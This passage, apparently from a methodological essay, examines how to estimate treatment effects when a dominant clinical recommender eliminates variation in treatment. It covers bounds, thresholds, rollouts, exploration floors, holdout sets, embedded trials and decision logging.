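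Both methods assume that the record contains every important difference between the patients on A and B who remain in the analysis. Even if it does, the estimate may not answer the hospital's question. An estimate based almost entirely on severe cases won't help a hospital decide whether the software should recommend B in mild cases. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) makes this objection and argues that limited overlap alone is not a reason to give up on estimating the effect for all patients.

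When a recommender dominates, the patients who count most may be those whose doctors never consult it, rather than those Lu and colleagues describe as "on the fence", for whom either treatment was plausible. If the record identifies those doctors, their patients will have scores near 0.3 while everyone else's are near zero, so they will make up most of the overlap population, however clear-cut their cases were. Lu and colleagues advise publishing a table of the weighted patients' characteristics, which would show this if it included doctors and hospitals.

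Neither method helps when overlap is equally poor for everyone. If every patient has a score of 0.003, overlap weights give every patient on B the same weight, so the analyst still compares 30 patients with 9,970. Trimming at 0.1 would remove every patient.

### Asking about a smaller change

An analyst who can't estimate what would happen if everyone took B may be able to estimate what would happen if somewhat more patients did. An incremental intervention multiplies each patient's odds of receiving B by a factor δ, so the new probability is

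q(x) = δe(x) / (δe(x) + 1 − e(x))

Doubling the odds raises a probability of 30% to 46%, and one of 4.35% to 8.3%. A probability of zero stays at zero, so the method never needs an outcome for B in a group where nobody received B. *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations* (McClean, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is why the method doesn't require overlap. The analyst averages the death rates on A and B in each group, using the new probabilities as weights, then subtracts current mortality. The method still assumes consistency and no unmeasured confounding.

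The result can look more informative than it is. Suppose 435 of 10,000 similar patients receive B, which cuts mortality from 10% to 8%. Doubling the odds of receiving B would lower overall mortality by only 0.08 points, with a margin of error of about 0.1 points. Because only 4% of patients would switch to B, both the effect and the margin are 4% of their size in the full comparison, where the margin is ±2.6 points. In both analyses, the effect is about 1.5 times its standard error, which gives roughly a 32% chance of detecting it.

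If nobody receives B, doubling the odds of receiving it leaves them at zero, so the estimated effect is exactly zero. This estimate is correct but provides no information about B. Ring and Schomaker object that incremental interventions resolve the conflict between the original question and the available data too one-sidedly, and that the results can be hard to interpret.

Comparisons among several treatments need extra care. Suppose drugs B and C are equally good, but most patients who might switch to B now take a poor drug, while most who might switch to C take a good one. Increasing the use of B would save more lives than increasing the use of C, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that B is better. McClean and colleagues propose trimmed comparisons that avoid this error and need less overlap than comparing all treatments in all patients.

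A modified treatment policy starts from the treatment each patient would have received and changes it by a rule, such as lowering every dose by a tenth. It requires only that similar patients sometimes received the changed treatment. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, suggest a related approach for children taking the HIV drug efavirenz. For each target concentration in the blood, they assign a child that concentration if it is common enough among similar children, and otherwise the nearest one that is. An analyst could do the same where a recommender has narrowed the range of doses. The resulting curve approximates what each target dose would do where data are plentiful, but not where they are scarce.

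### The naloxone laws

*When effects cannot be estimated* (Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2021) uses a modified policy to study how American naloxone laws affected overdose deaths in 2018. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and the laws let doctors prescribe it and pharmacists dispense it to people such as the friends and relatives of drug users.

The usual estimand would compare a country in which every state had such a law from 2007 onwards with one in which no state ever did. The data could not support an estimate for either scenario. In 2007, all but one of the states analysed had a very low estimated probability of having a law. By 2017 every state had one, and the estimated probability of still lacking one was below 1% in each state.

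Rudolph and colleagues instead asked what would have happened if each state had passed its law a year later. In each year, the rule is

new status = no law, if the state passed its law that year; otherwise unchanged

For a state that passed its law in 2014, the comparison requires similar states that had no law that year, even if they passed one later. The team's check for extreme weights found no problem in any year. Still, once the last six states passed their laws, no state without one remained, so the data contain no direct example of what would have happened if those six had waited another year.

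The estimated effect of a year's delay was 1.51 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people aged 12 and over, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.16 to 3.18). Rudolph and colleagues warn against interpreting the estimate as causal. They had probably not measured everything that drives overdose deaths, and one state's law may affect its neighbours. In 31% of states, a law protecting people who call for help during an overdose also passed in the same year.

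The study also shows how an analyst can create an overlap problem by mistake. When the team estimated each county's probability of having a law by 2014, 33% of counties had probabilities below 1% or above 99%, but no states did when the team estimated the probability for each state. States pass these laws, and the county data included enough state characteristics to identify each county's state and therefore whether it had a law. The same could happen with a recommender that whole hospitals adopt, if an analyst predicts adoption from individual patients' records.

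A health system could estimate what would have happened if each of its hospitals had adopted the recommender a year later. That estimate would include all of the recommender's effects, such as those of any warnings it gives or errors it catches, and would not isolate the effect of choosing treatment A over treatment B.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who still wants to answer the original question can report the range of answers that fit the records. If the outcome is death and nobody receives B, mortality on B could be anything from 0% to 100%. If mortality on A is 10%, the effect of moving everyone to B could be anything from a 10 percentage point decrease in mortality to a 90 percentage point increase.

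The range is narrower if only some kinds of patients never receive B. Let m be their share of all patients, and let μ be the average mortality on B among the rest, which the analyst can estimate. Mortality if everyone took B is then

E[Y(B)] = (1 − m) × μ + m × (unknown mortality)

Since the unknown figure lies between 0 and 1,

(1 − m) × μ ≤ E[Y(B)] ≤ (1 − m) × μ + m

Subtracting mortality on A gives bounds of width m on the average effect. If other patients never receive A, their share adds to the width.

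Suppose mortality is 10% on A, and 5% on B among the kinds of patients who sometimes receive it.

| Share who never receive B | Mortality if everyone took B | Effect of B compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% to 6.9% | −5.1 to −3.1 points |
| 10% | 4.5% to 14.5% | −5.5 to +4.5 points |
| 100% | 0% to 100% | −10 to +90 points |

At 2%, the records show that B is better on average, whatever it does to the missing patients. At 10% they no longer do.

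*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) extends this to patients who could receive either treatment but are very unlikely to receive one of them. The analyst chooses a cutoff and makes worst-case assumptions about patients whose scores are more extreme. A stricter cutoff widens the bounds but removes the patients whose huge weights make ordinary estimates unstable. The method tries many cutoffs, corrects for having searched among them, and reports the narrowest interval.

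They applied it to 5,735 patients at five American medical centres. Of these, 2,184 had a right heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to measure pressures. A standard confidence interval for the procedure's effect on 30-day survival covered every possible value, from −100 to +100 percentage points. The new interval ran from −10 to −3 points, which suggests that the procedure lowered survival. The new interval was narrow because few patients had extreme scores.

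The bounds allow for missing overlap but not for unmeasured confounding. If doctors gave catheters to patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show, the true effect could lie outside the interval. Worst-case bounds that allow for any amount of unmeasured confounding always include zero, so they cannot show which treatment is better.

### Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes

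The worst case is often absurd. If 6% of 60-year-olds die on B, nobody would expect 100% of 61-year-olds to die on it. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this intuition into a limit L on how fast average outcomes can change from one kind of patient to another:

|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L × distance between x₁ and x₂

Let μ(x) be the average mortality on B for patients of kind x. If some patients of kind x′ received B, then μ(x) can differ from μ(x′) by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Each group with data on B gives such a range, and μ(x) must lie in all of them. Khan and colleagues proved that groups without data on B add no restrictions, so a simple formula gives the bounds.

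The recommender described earlier gave B only to younger patients. Among patients who received B, 4% of 50-year-olds and 6% of 60-year-olds died. All 80-year-olds received A, and 12% of them died.

| Largest change in mortality per year of age | Mortality on B at age 80 | Compared with 12% on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2% to 10% | B is better |
| 0.3 points | 0% to 12% | B is at least as good |
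| 0.5 points | 0% to 16% | Unclear |

The data rule out any limit below 0.2 points a year, because mortality rises by two points between ages 50 and 60. They can't rule out a much steeper rise after 60. Khan and colleagues advise analysts to work out which values of L would support the decision and ask whether those values are plausible, rather than settle on one value. Here B is a safe choice for 80-year-olds only if mortality on it rises by at most 0.3 points a year. A doctor might reasonably doubt that, since mortality usually rises faster at older ages.

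Khan and colleagues tested the method with real data and simulated policies. One test used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, for which Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random. They kept only the visits that fitted a policy of never showing certain articles to certain users, then used these visits to estimate the click rate under policies that would show those articles to more people. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked overlap, depending on the policy. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds. Simply extrapolating from a fitted model overestimated the click rate.

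The other test used data on yeast proteins. With L = 1, which was too small, the assumption usually fitted samples of 1,000, but larger samples showed that it was false, and by 3,000 the method could no longer produce bounds. With L = 3, the bounds contained the true value, to within a small tolerance, in 65% of samples of 1,000 and 97% of samples of 10,000.

As those figures show, the bounds can miss the truth in small samples, and Khan and colleagues do not provide confidence intervals to account for this. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) offers intervals that are valid if its smoothness assumption holds. In detailed health records, most patients differ in many ways, so distances are large and the bounds become wide. The method also measures distance from patients who received B, so if nobody did, it cannot narrow the worst-case bounds.

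### Thresholds in the software

Software can create variation in treatment that has little to do with a patient's prognosis. An analyst can use this variation as a natural experiment if it meets the conditions for an instrumental variable, as a doctor's prescribing habits sometimes do.

A cutoff in a risk score can meet these conditions. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluates an alert that called for action when a hospital patient's score reached 65. The researchers compared 350 patients who scored 65 or slightly more with 603 who scored slightly less. They found no unusual number of patients on one side of the cutoff, which could have meant that staff had altered measurements to trigger or avoid the alert. A scoping review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*,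 reports that patients near the cutoff were less likely to need an escalation in care if they triggered the alert.

The estimate covers only patients who scored within seven points of the cutoff, about a tenth of the total. It measures the effect of the alert as a whole, not of any particular treatment. To estimate a treatment's effect from it, the analyst has to assume that the alert affects patients only by changing their treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this approach, which treats recommendations as encouragements. The assumption would fail if, for example, nurses watched patients more closely after an alert.

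When doctors don't always follow the software, crossing the cutoff only makes B more likely. Suppose 20% of patients just below it receive B and 70% of those just above do, while mortality is 11% below and 10% above. Then

effect of B = (10% − 11%) / (70% − 20%) = −2 points

for patients whose treatment depended on the advice, provided that no doctor responds to advice by doing the opposite.

The boundary may be hard to locate when an algorithm uses many inputs. Narita and Yata find it by running the algorithm on many slightly altered copies of each patient's data. If it recommends A for some copies and B for others, the patient is near a boundary and can enter the comparison. If it recommends the same treatment every time, they drop the patient unless the recommendation itself involved chance.

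If a recommender switches drugs at a threshold where doctors also change something else, an analyst cannot separate the two effects. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes jumps in mortality at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, in 1989 records of pneumonia patients, probably because doctors changed treatment at those levels.

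A threshold with no medical meaning is safer. According to *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record*, Duke University's health system set the cutoff for its readmission score to flag the top 25% of patients because staff had time to help about that many. It also expected that it might have to reset the cutoff later. If it did, patients with the same score would get extra help in one period but not in another, which would give researchers another comparison.

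### Rollouts, updates, outages and vendors

Hospitals usually adopt a system at different times, so an analyst can take the change in mortality at hospitals that have just adopted it and subtract the change over the same months at hospitals that haven't. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that mortality would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. That may be false if hospitals hire staff or reorganise a ward at the same time as they adopt the system.

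Comparing a hospital only with its own past is riskier, because care may have been improving anyway. The scoping review describes an evaluation in which a before-and-after comparison suggested lower mortality. After the researchers subtracted the change in a comparison group, the estimate was imprecise and compatible with no effect.

Suppose adoption cuts the share of patients on B from 30% to 4.35%, and mortality falls by half a percentage point more than at the other hospitals. If the change in treatment explains all of this, A lowers mortality by 0.5/0.2565, or about two points, compared with B. With 10,000 patients in each group before and after, the margin of error would be about 4.6 points, so a useful estimate would need far more patients. The comparison is no longer possible once every hospital has adopted the system, as happened with the naloxone laws.

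Some hospitals run a new tool silently before they show its advice to clinicians. Records from that period are particularly valuable if the hospital keeps the hidden advice, because an analyst can identify patients for whom the tool made the same recommendation and see how doctors treated them without it.

When an update changes the advice from A to B, an analyst can compare patients seen shortly before it with those seen shortly after. If the vendor keeps the old version, the analyst can run both versions on every patient and compare only those for whom the versions disagree. If outcomes also changed on the day of the update among patients for whom the versions agree, something other than the new advice was probably responsible. This design fails when the vendor changes the advice because of new research that doctors have also read, since they may have started switching treatments before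 the update.

Outages could restore some treatment overlap because doctors must decide alone, but they are short. With 10,000 patients a year, a one-day outage affects about 27, of whom eight would receive B if doctors returned to their old habits. Years of outages might add up to a useful sample. But an outage that also disrupts laboratory results or staffing could harm patients in ways unrelated to the choice of drug.

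Hospitals that use different vendors offer a longer-lasting comparison, since models from different companies sometimes disagree about the same patient. If one vendor's system favours treatment A and another's favours B, the analyst can compare similar patients across the two groups of hospitals. The comparison could be biased if richer or more specialised hospitals prefer a particular vendor. Here too, the analyst can check patients for whom both systems give the same advice. If their mortality differs between the two groups, the hospitals differ in more than their software.

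### Why users and non-users are a poor comparison

It would be simpler to compare patients whose doctors consulted the recommender with patients whose doctors did not, but doctors choose when to consult it. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients are hard cases with 18% mortality, the other 8,000 have 8% mortality, and the recommender has no effect on anyone. If doctors consult it for three quarters of the hard cases and a quarter of the others, mortality is

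(1,500 × 18% + 2,000 × 8%) / 3,500 ≈ 12.3%

among patients whose doctors consulted it, and 8.8% among the rest. The recommender appears to kill more than three patients in every hundred.

Adjusting for severity would solve this if the record captured what made a case hard, but doctors often seek advice because of doubts they never record. The bias can also go the other way, if the doctors who use the system most are more careful in general. And if non-users have picked up the system's usual treatment choices from colleagues, the two groups will hardly differ in treatment.

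### Older records and other places

The records from before the recommender still contain the old overlap. An analyst can estimate the effect of B in each group of patients from those years and average the results according to today's mix of patients:

effect today = Σ effect in old records for patients of kind x × today's share of kind x

This assumes that the effect within each group has not changed. It can't be used for a drug that is newer than the recommender.

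The records for both treatments must come from the same years. Suppose mortality was 10% on each drug in 2020, and better nursing has since lowered it to 8% on each. Comparing patients on B in 2020 with patients on A today would make A look two percentage points better, although the drugs are equally good. Comparing the two drugs within 2020 gives the correct difference of zero.

Even a comparison of patients treated in the same years can go out of date, as may have happened with beta-blockers once hospitals began to reopen blocked arteries. An analyst can allow for this by assuming a limit on how fast the effect changes over time, much as Khan and colleagues limit how fast outcomes change between patients. Suppose five years of old records showed that B cut mortality by two points, with a margin of error of half a point. If the effect can change by up to 0.2 points a year, the benefit after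 six years lies between 0.3 and 3.7 points. After seven and a half years, the range reaches zero and the old records no longer show that B is better. The 0.2-point limit is a judgement, and a single new procedure could suddenly change the effect by more than that.

Places where doctors don't use the recommender can provide current records of both treatments. If OpenEvidence came to dominate American practice, for instance, European hospitals might still give A to some patients and B to similar ones. The analyst should compare A with B inside Europe and then apply the difference to American patients, because comparing Europeans on B with Americans on A would mix the effect of the drug with every other difference between European and American care.

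That approach requires the drugs' relative effect to be the same in both places for patients with the same recorded characteristics. An analyst can partly check this by comparing similar patients who received A in each place. If 10% of them die in America and 7% in Europe, the records are missing something about the patients or their care. The drugs might still differ by the same amount in both places, but the analyst would need a medical reason to think so.

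## How to keep alternatives in the data, and what it costs

A hospital that wants to keep learning how B compares with A can arrange for some patients to receive B at random. Chance is unrelated to a patient's prognosis, so apart from luck the groups differ only in what the hospital randomized. The hospital can randomize the treatment, the recommendation or the use of the system, depending on which effect it wants to measure.

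### What to randomize

Suppose clinicians in the running example always consult the recommender, defer to it 95% of the time and otherwise give B to 30% of patients. Suppose also that B cuts mortality from 10% to 5%. If the hospital randomizes the treatment itself and everyone takes the assigned drug, mortality in the two groups will differ by five percentage points.

If the hospital randomizes the recommendation, 96.5% of patients whose clinicians are advised to use B will receive it, compared with 1.5% of the others. Mortality will differ between the groups by 0.95 × 5, or 4.75 points, which is the effect of the advice. Dividing by 0.95 gives the effect of the drug among patients whose clinicians follow the advice, provided that the advice affects patients only through the choice of drug. The experiment is efficient because of the same high deference that removes B from ordinary records.

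Randomizing access to the system is a less direct way to compare the drugs. If the system appears for a random half of patients, 1.5% of them will receive B, compared with 30% of the rest, so access will raise mortality by 0.285 × 5, or about 1.4 points. But if the same software also warned about dangerous drug combinations, and the warnings lowered mortality by 1.4 points, the experiment would show no difference in mortality. That result would be correct for the system as a whole, but it would hide that B is a much better drug.

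Clinicians who see the advice for some patients may also apply it to others, which a health system can prevent by randomizing whole hospitals. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such cluster-randomized trials because they isolate a model's influence on decisions and outcomes. However, patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The number of patients must grow by a factor of

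1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 500 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 6.

| What the experimenter randomizes | What the comparison measures | Patients needed to compare B with A |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Effect of assigning B instead of A | Baseline |
| Recommendation | Effect of advising B instead of A | 1.1 times as many |
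| Access, patient by patient | Effect of the whole system | 12 times as many |
| Access, hospital by hospital | Effect of the whole system, including on how staff work | 74 times as many |

The last two figures also assume that the recommender influences only this one choice. A health system could instead compare the drugs by giving some hospitals a version that favours A and others a version that favours B. That would take about 7 times as many patients as the baseline.

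Cluster trials are still the better design for deciding whether to buy the software. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that these trials can be expensive, hard to organize or unethical, and that the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

### The price of an exploration floor

An exploration floor is a minimum probability of randomly assigning a patient to each acceptable treatment. Suppose the software in the running example would otherwise give everyone A, and the hospital sets a floor of 2%. About 200 of its 10,000 patients then receive B by chance each year. Every kind of patient for whom B is acceptable has a propensity score of at least 0.02, so overlap holds by design and no patient counts as more than 50 patients in the analysis.

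If B is one percentage point worse than A, the floor causes two extra deaths a year. If B is five points better, the standard error after a year is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 9,800) ≈ 0.016

which gives an interval of about ±3 points, enough to detect the benefit roughly nine times in ten. Meanwhile, leaving the other 9,800 patients on A costs about 490 avoidable deaths a year.

| Share assigned B | Patients on B each year | Extra deaths a year if B is one point worse | Margin of error if B is five points better | Avoidable deaths a year on A if B is five points better |
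|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | ±4.3 points | 495 |
| 2% | 200 | 2 | ±3.1 points | 490 |
| 5% | 500 | 5 | ±2.0 points | 475 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | ±1.5 points | 450 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | ±1.0 points | 250 |

The floor reduces these deaths from 500 a year to 490, and without it the hospital would have no way of finding out that B would have prevented them. But a small floor makes this slow to learn. The outcome is death within a year, so results for the first year's patients are complete only at the end of the second year. By then, about 980 people have died who would have lived on B.

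A low floor is also poor at detecting small differences. To have an 80% chance of showing that B is one point worse, the hospital would need about 7,800 patients on B, which would take 39 years. By then the floor would have caused about 78 deaths. A hospital using a 2% floor should expect to find only large errors, and should decide in advance when to stop.

### A toothbrushing app with probability limits

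An algorithm can also raise or lower the probability of each option as results come in, within fixed limits. Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well, used such an algorithm in a clinical trial (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt, based on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. An electric toothbrush recorded the result. Every Sunday the algorithm updated its estimates using everyone's data. The higher the estimated probability that a prompt would help in a given situation, the more likely the algorithm was to send one.

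To prevent lock-in, the designers kept the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the rule is

probability used = min(π_max, max(π, π_min))

where π is the probability the algorithm would otherwise choose. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in simulations. The trial used a smooth curve with an upper and a lower limit instead of a sharp cutoff. The purpose, according to Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, was to leave enough variation to answer scientific questions after the trial.

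The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days. A software fault made seven people's data unusable, leaving 72 people and 10,080 decisions. With the probability of each option kept between 0.1 and 0.9, at least about 1,000 of those decisions would be expected to go each way, whatever the algorithm estimated.

Trella and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had learned real effects or chance patterns. For each of 16 situations, they reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the results with the actual trial. The algorithm seemed to have learned that a prompt helped in the evening when someone had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. It also seemed to have learned that a prompt did not help in the morning when someone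 was already brushing almost ideally and using the app. In a third situation, the apparent benefit looked like chance.

Data from such trials can also improve later systems. The HeartSteps project, which encourages people with heart disease to be more active, randomized activity suggestions twice a day with probability 0.5. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes how researchers used the data to build simulations and starting estimates for the next algorithm.

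This approach is much harder to use for choosing between drugs for a serious disease. Toothbrush data arrive within hours and a useless prompt does little harm, whereas deaths within a year take a year to count and a bad drug assignment may be fatal. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that rapid randomization may be acceptable in a mobile app and unethical for a high-risk treatment.

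### Holding some patients out

A hospital can leave the system's recommendations unchanged but withhold them for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout set. Liley and colleagues suggested this as a remedy for naive updating, in which a new risk score is trained on data affected by the old one. Training the new score on the holdout set would avoid those effects because doctors never saw the old score for these patients.

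The group must be large enough to train an accurate score, but its members go without the score's benefits. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, express the trade-off as a total cost:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on n people. The cost could be the chance of developing the disease. Adding one person to the holdout set raises that person's expected cost by k₁ − k₂(n) but slightly improves care for everyone else. The best holdout size is where these two effects balance.

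Their example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it only to some women. The researchers imagined a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score retrained every five years, which makes N 400,000. They assumed that the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk would take aspirin. The best holdout set contained about 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which assumed less about how accuracy improves with more data, gave 13,313. Both led to nearly the same number of cases over five years, 8,172 and 8,164.

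On those figures, going without the score would cause roughly 17 to 32 extra cases among the held-out women, while the score would prevent at least 600 in the whole population. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. They also describe aspirin as cutting the risk by 37%, but their formula uses a cut of 63%. This discrepancy probably affects the number of cases more than the best holdout size, since a weaker drug reduces both the harm and the benefit of a holdout.

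When in doubt, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise making the holdout set somewhat too large, because total cost rises slowly above the best size but can rise quickly below it. The share of patients held out can be smaller in a larger population. For example, if the score's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of the holdout set, a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large.

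A holdout set is less useful for comparing A and B. If the hospital in the running example held out 1,000 patients and doctors returned to their old habits, 300 would receive B. That is more than a 2% floor provides, but doctors would again be choosing who got B, so the old confounding could return. Doctors might also have become used to prescribing A. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that some clinicians could treat only held-out patients, but this works only if those clinicians don't remember what they learned from the score. The best use of a holdout set is to measure the system's effect by comparing held-out patients with everyone else.

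### A drug trial inside routine care

The Diuretic Comparison Project, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), randomized the treatment itself with little disruption to ordinary care. It compared two old blood pressure drugs, hydrochlorothiazide and chlorthalidone. Doctors mostly prescribed hydrochlorothiazide, although American guidelines in 2017 preferred chlorthalidone. Health records did not resolve the disagreement. *Comparison of Cardiovascular and Safety Outcomes of Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide*, an analysis of records from 730,255 people, found no difference in effectiveness but more side effects with chlorthalidone.

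The trial ran from June 2016 to June 2022 in 72 VA health systems. According to *Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide and Kidney Outcomes in Patients With Hypertension*, researchers first asked primary care doctors for consent through the electronic record. They then searched the records of those doctors' patients for people aged 65 or over taking hydrochlorothiazide, posted them information and asked for their consent by telephone. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 13,523 participants to stay on hydrochlorothiazide or switch to an equivalent dose of chlorthalidone. Anand, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating per-protocol adherence definitions in a large pragmatic clinical trial*, explain that staff arranged only the first prescription. After that, the patients' own doctors managed the treatment, and the researchers collected outcomes from health records,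 insurance claims and the national death index.

This put 6,756 people on the less common drug. A 2% floor in the running example would take 34 years to do the same.

Only about 60% of patients took their assigned drug without interruption. Of those assigned chlorthalidone, 10.2% switched back to hydrochlorothiazide, while 2.6% of those assigned hydrochlorothiazide switched to chlorthalidone. Others stopped or had long gaps between refills. The main analysis therefore compared patients by the drug they were randomly assigned, which preserves the benefits of randomization but measures the effect of a decision to switch more than the effect of taking the drug. Anand and colleagues also analyzed patients who kept to their treatment. Over five years, the risk of cardiovascular disease or death from causes other than cancer was 1.36 times as high on chlorthalidone, but the interval ran from 0.96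 to 2.12, so this does not establish a difference. This analysis also had to adjust for the reasons people stopped, much as an ordinary study of records would.

Everyone in the trial was already taking hydrochlorothiazide, so it tested whether to switch such patients, not which drug to give someone who had taken neither. A trial run through a dominant recommender would have the same limitation if it enrolled only patients already on A.

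Clinicians seem to have tolerated the trial well. In *Provider experiences with and attitudes about an embedded pragmatic clinical trial*, a survey of 180 participating clinicians, two thirds thought the time required was reasonable and only two thought the trial had harmed their relationship with patients. All had agreed to take part, so the survey probably missed clinicians who disliked the idea.

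### Separate trials or permanent exploration?

For a single important question, a separate trial is better than a floor. A trial that split patients equally would need about 1,115 people to match the precision of a 2% floor after one year. The hospital in the running example could enrol them in six weeks and have results after about 13 months instead of 24. If B were five points better, about 530 avoidable deaths would occur before the switch instead of 980. If B were one point worse, the trial would cause about six extra deaths, compared with four from two years of the floor. Trial participants also know they are in a trial, and an independent committee can stop it early.

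The usual objection to trials is that they cover few questions. The VA project spent six years on one pair of drugs, while a recommender may advise on thousands of choices for many kinds of patients. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, add that conventional trials suit AI badly because developers update the software faster than researchers can finish testing it. This is a strong objection to testing a particular version of a model, but a weaker one to comparing two drugs, because the drugs stay the same when the software changes.

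A floor may also provide too little data to answer a question. In a subgroup of 500 patients a year, like the one in the lock-in example, a 2% floor would give B to ten people a year, so it would take 20 years to reach the 200 needed to detect even a five-point benefit reliably. Twenty health systems with subgroups of that size could reach 200 in one year by pooling their data, and a vendor with customers in many of them would be well placed to organize this. A floor is most useful as a permanent check for large errors or changes over time, with a separate trial to follow up anything suspicious.

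### What the software must record

Analysts can make little use of randomization if they cannot tell how it worked, so the log for each decision should contain at least five items.

| Item | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | To measure deference and compare patients according to the advice |
| Software version | To separate the effects of an update from those of other changes |
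| Assignment probability | To weight patients correctly |
| Treatment the patient received | To detect overrides, switches and prescriptions nobody collected |
| Reason for any override | To judge whether overridden patients were sicker or healthier than the rest |

The assignment probability is easy to overlook. Suppose a hospital uses a 2% floor in winter, when mortality is 12%, and a 10% floor in summer, when mortality is 8%. It treats 5,000 patients in each season, and the drugs are equally good. Of the 600 patients on B, 500 are treated in summer, so mortality is 8.7% on B and 10.1% on A, and B looks 1.4 points better. If the log includes the probabilities, the analyst can weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of getting the drug they received. Each winter patient on B then counts as 50 and each summer patient on B as 10, and mortality is 10% on both drugs. An adaptive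 algorithm may change its probabilities every week, so an analyst who lacks them can easily mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the drug.

The log must also preserve the data the software had when it made each decision. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a HeartSteps trial in which step counts sometimes arrived late and the algorithm used estimates instead. Nobody saved the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them, so researchers could not reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions. In MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use, the team discovered mid-trial that the software was getting the time of day wrong. They gave the corrected version a new number so analysts could tell which version made each decision. Oralytics also saved the seeds of its random number generators, so its random choices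 can be repeated exactly.

Logs for language models need more detail because the models' answers vary. Fosset and colleagues note that this variation also makes the models hard to specify in a trial protocol. A useful log would include the full question and answer. Even then, the record may contain an order for B when the patient never took it. Anand and colleagues found that pharmacy records rarely included the date someone stopped a drug, so they inferred when people had stopped from gaps of more than 90 days.

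### When is it right to treat patients differently?

The standard ethical condition for randomizing patients is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. A dominant recommender makes this condition harder to judge, because it can bring doctors into agreement without any new evidence. An ethics committee that polled those doctors might conclude that the question was settled. The committee should instead ask what evidence the agreement is based on.

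Where good trials have settled the question, uniform care is right. If B were known to be five points worse, the old variation in treatment would have caused 150 deaths a year, and a recommender that ended it would have prevented them. A 2% floor would then cause ten deaths a year to confirm a known result, so the hospital should remove B from the list of acceptable treatments. Evidence can go out of date, as it did for some patients on beta-blockers, but running a new trial when other care changes is easier to justify than randomizing patients indefinitely.

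Consent is harder to settle. If software assigns B at random without telling anyone, a patient who asks why they were given it gets a false answer. Someone who favours a floor could point to ordinary care, where patients already get A or B depending on which doctor they see and nobody asks for their consent to that, but those doctors believe the drug suits the patient and can explain why. The VA project shows that asking is feasible on a large scale, since patients agreed by telephone and the ethics board waived the requirement to document their consent. Asking does reduce the number of patients included. If half of patients declined, a 2% floor would put 100 people on B each year instead of 200, the margin of error would grow from 3.1 to 4.4 points, and the results would describe only the people who agreed.

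Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be unethical, because an outdated or biased score harms everyone, whereas a holdout set limits any harm from missing information to the patients in it. They accept that the argument fails where it would be intolerable for even one patient to go without the score, and think it applies most easily to conditions such as tooth decay. The argument also depends on the hospital using the holdout data to update the score, since otherwise those patients would go without it to no one's benefit.

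A developer can preserve some variation in treatment without randomizing anyone by having the software make no recommendation when a treatment's effect is uncertain. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, propose calculating a range for the treatment's effect on each kind of patient, allowing for both chance and a chosen amount of unmeasured confounding. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system can leave the decision to the doctor.

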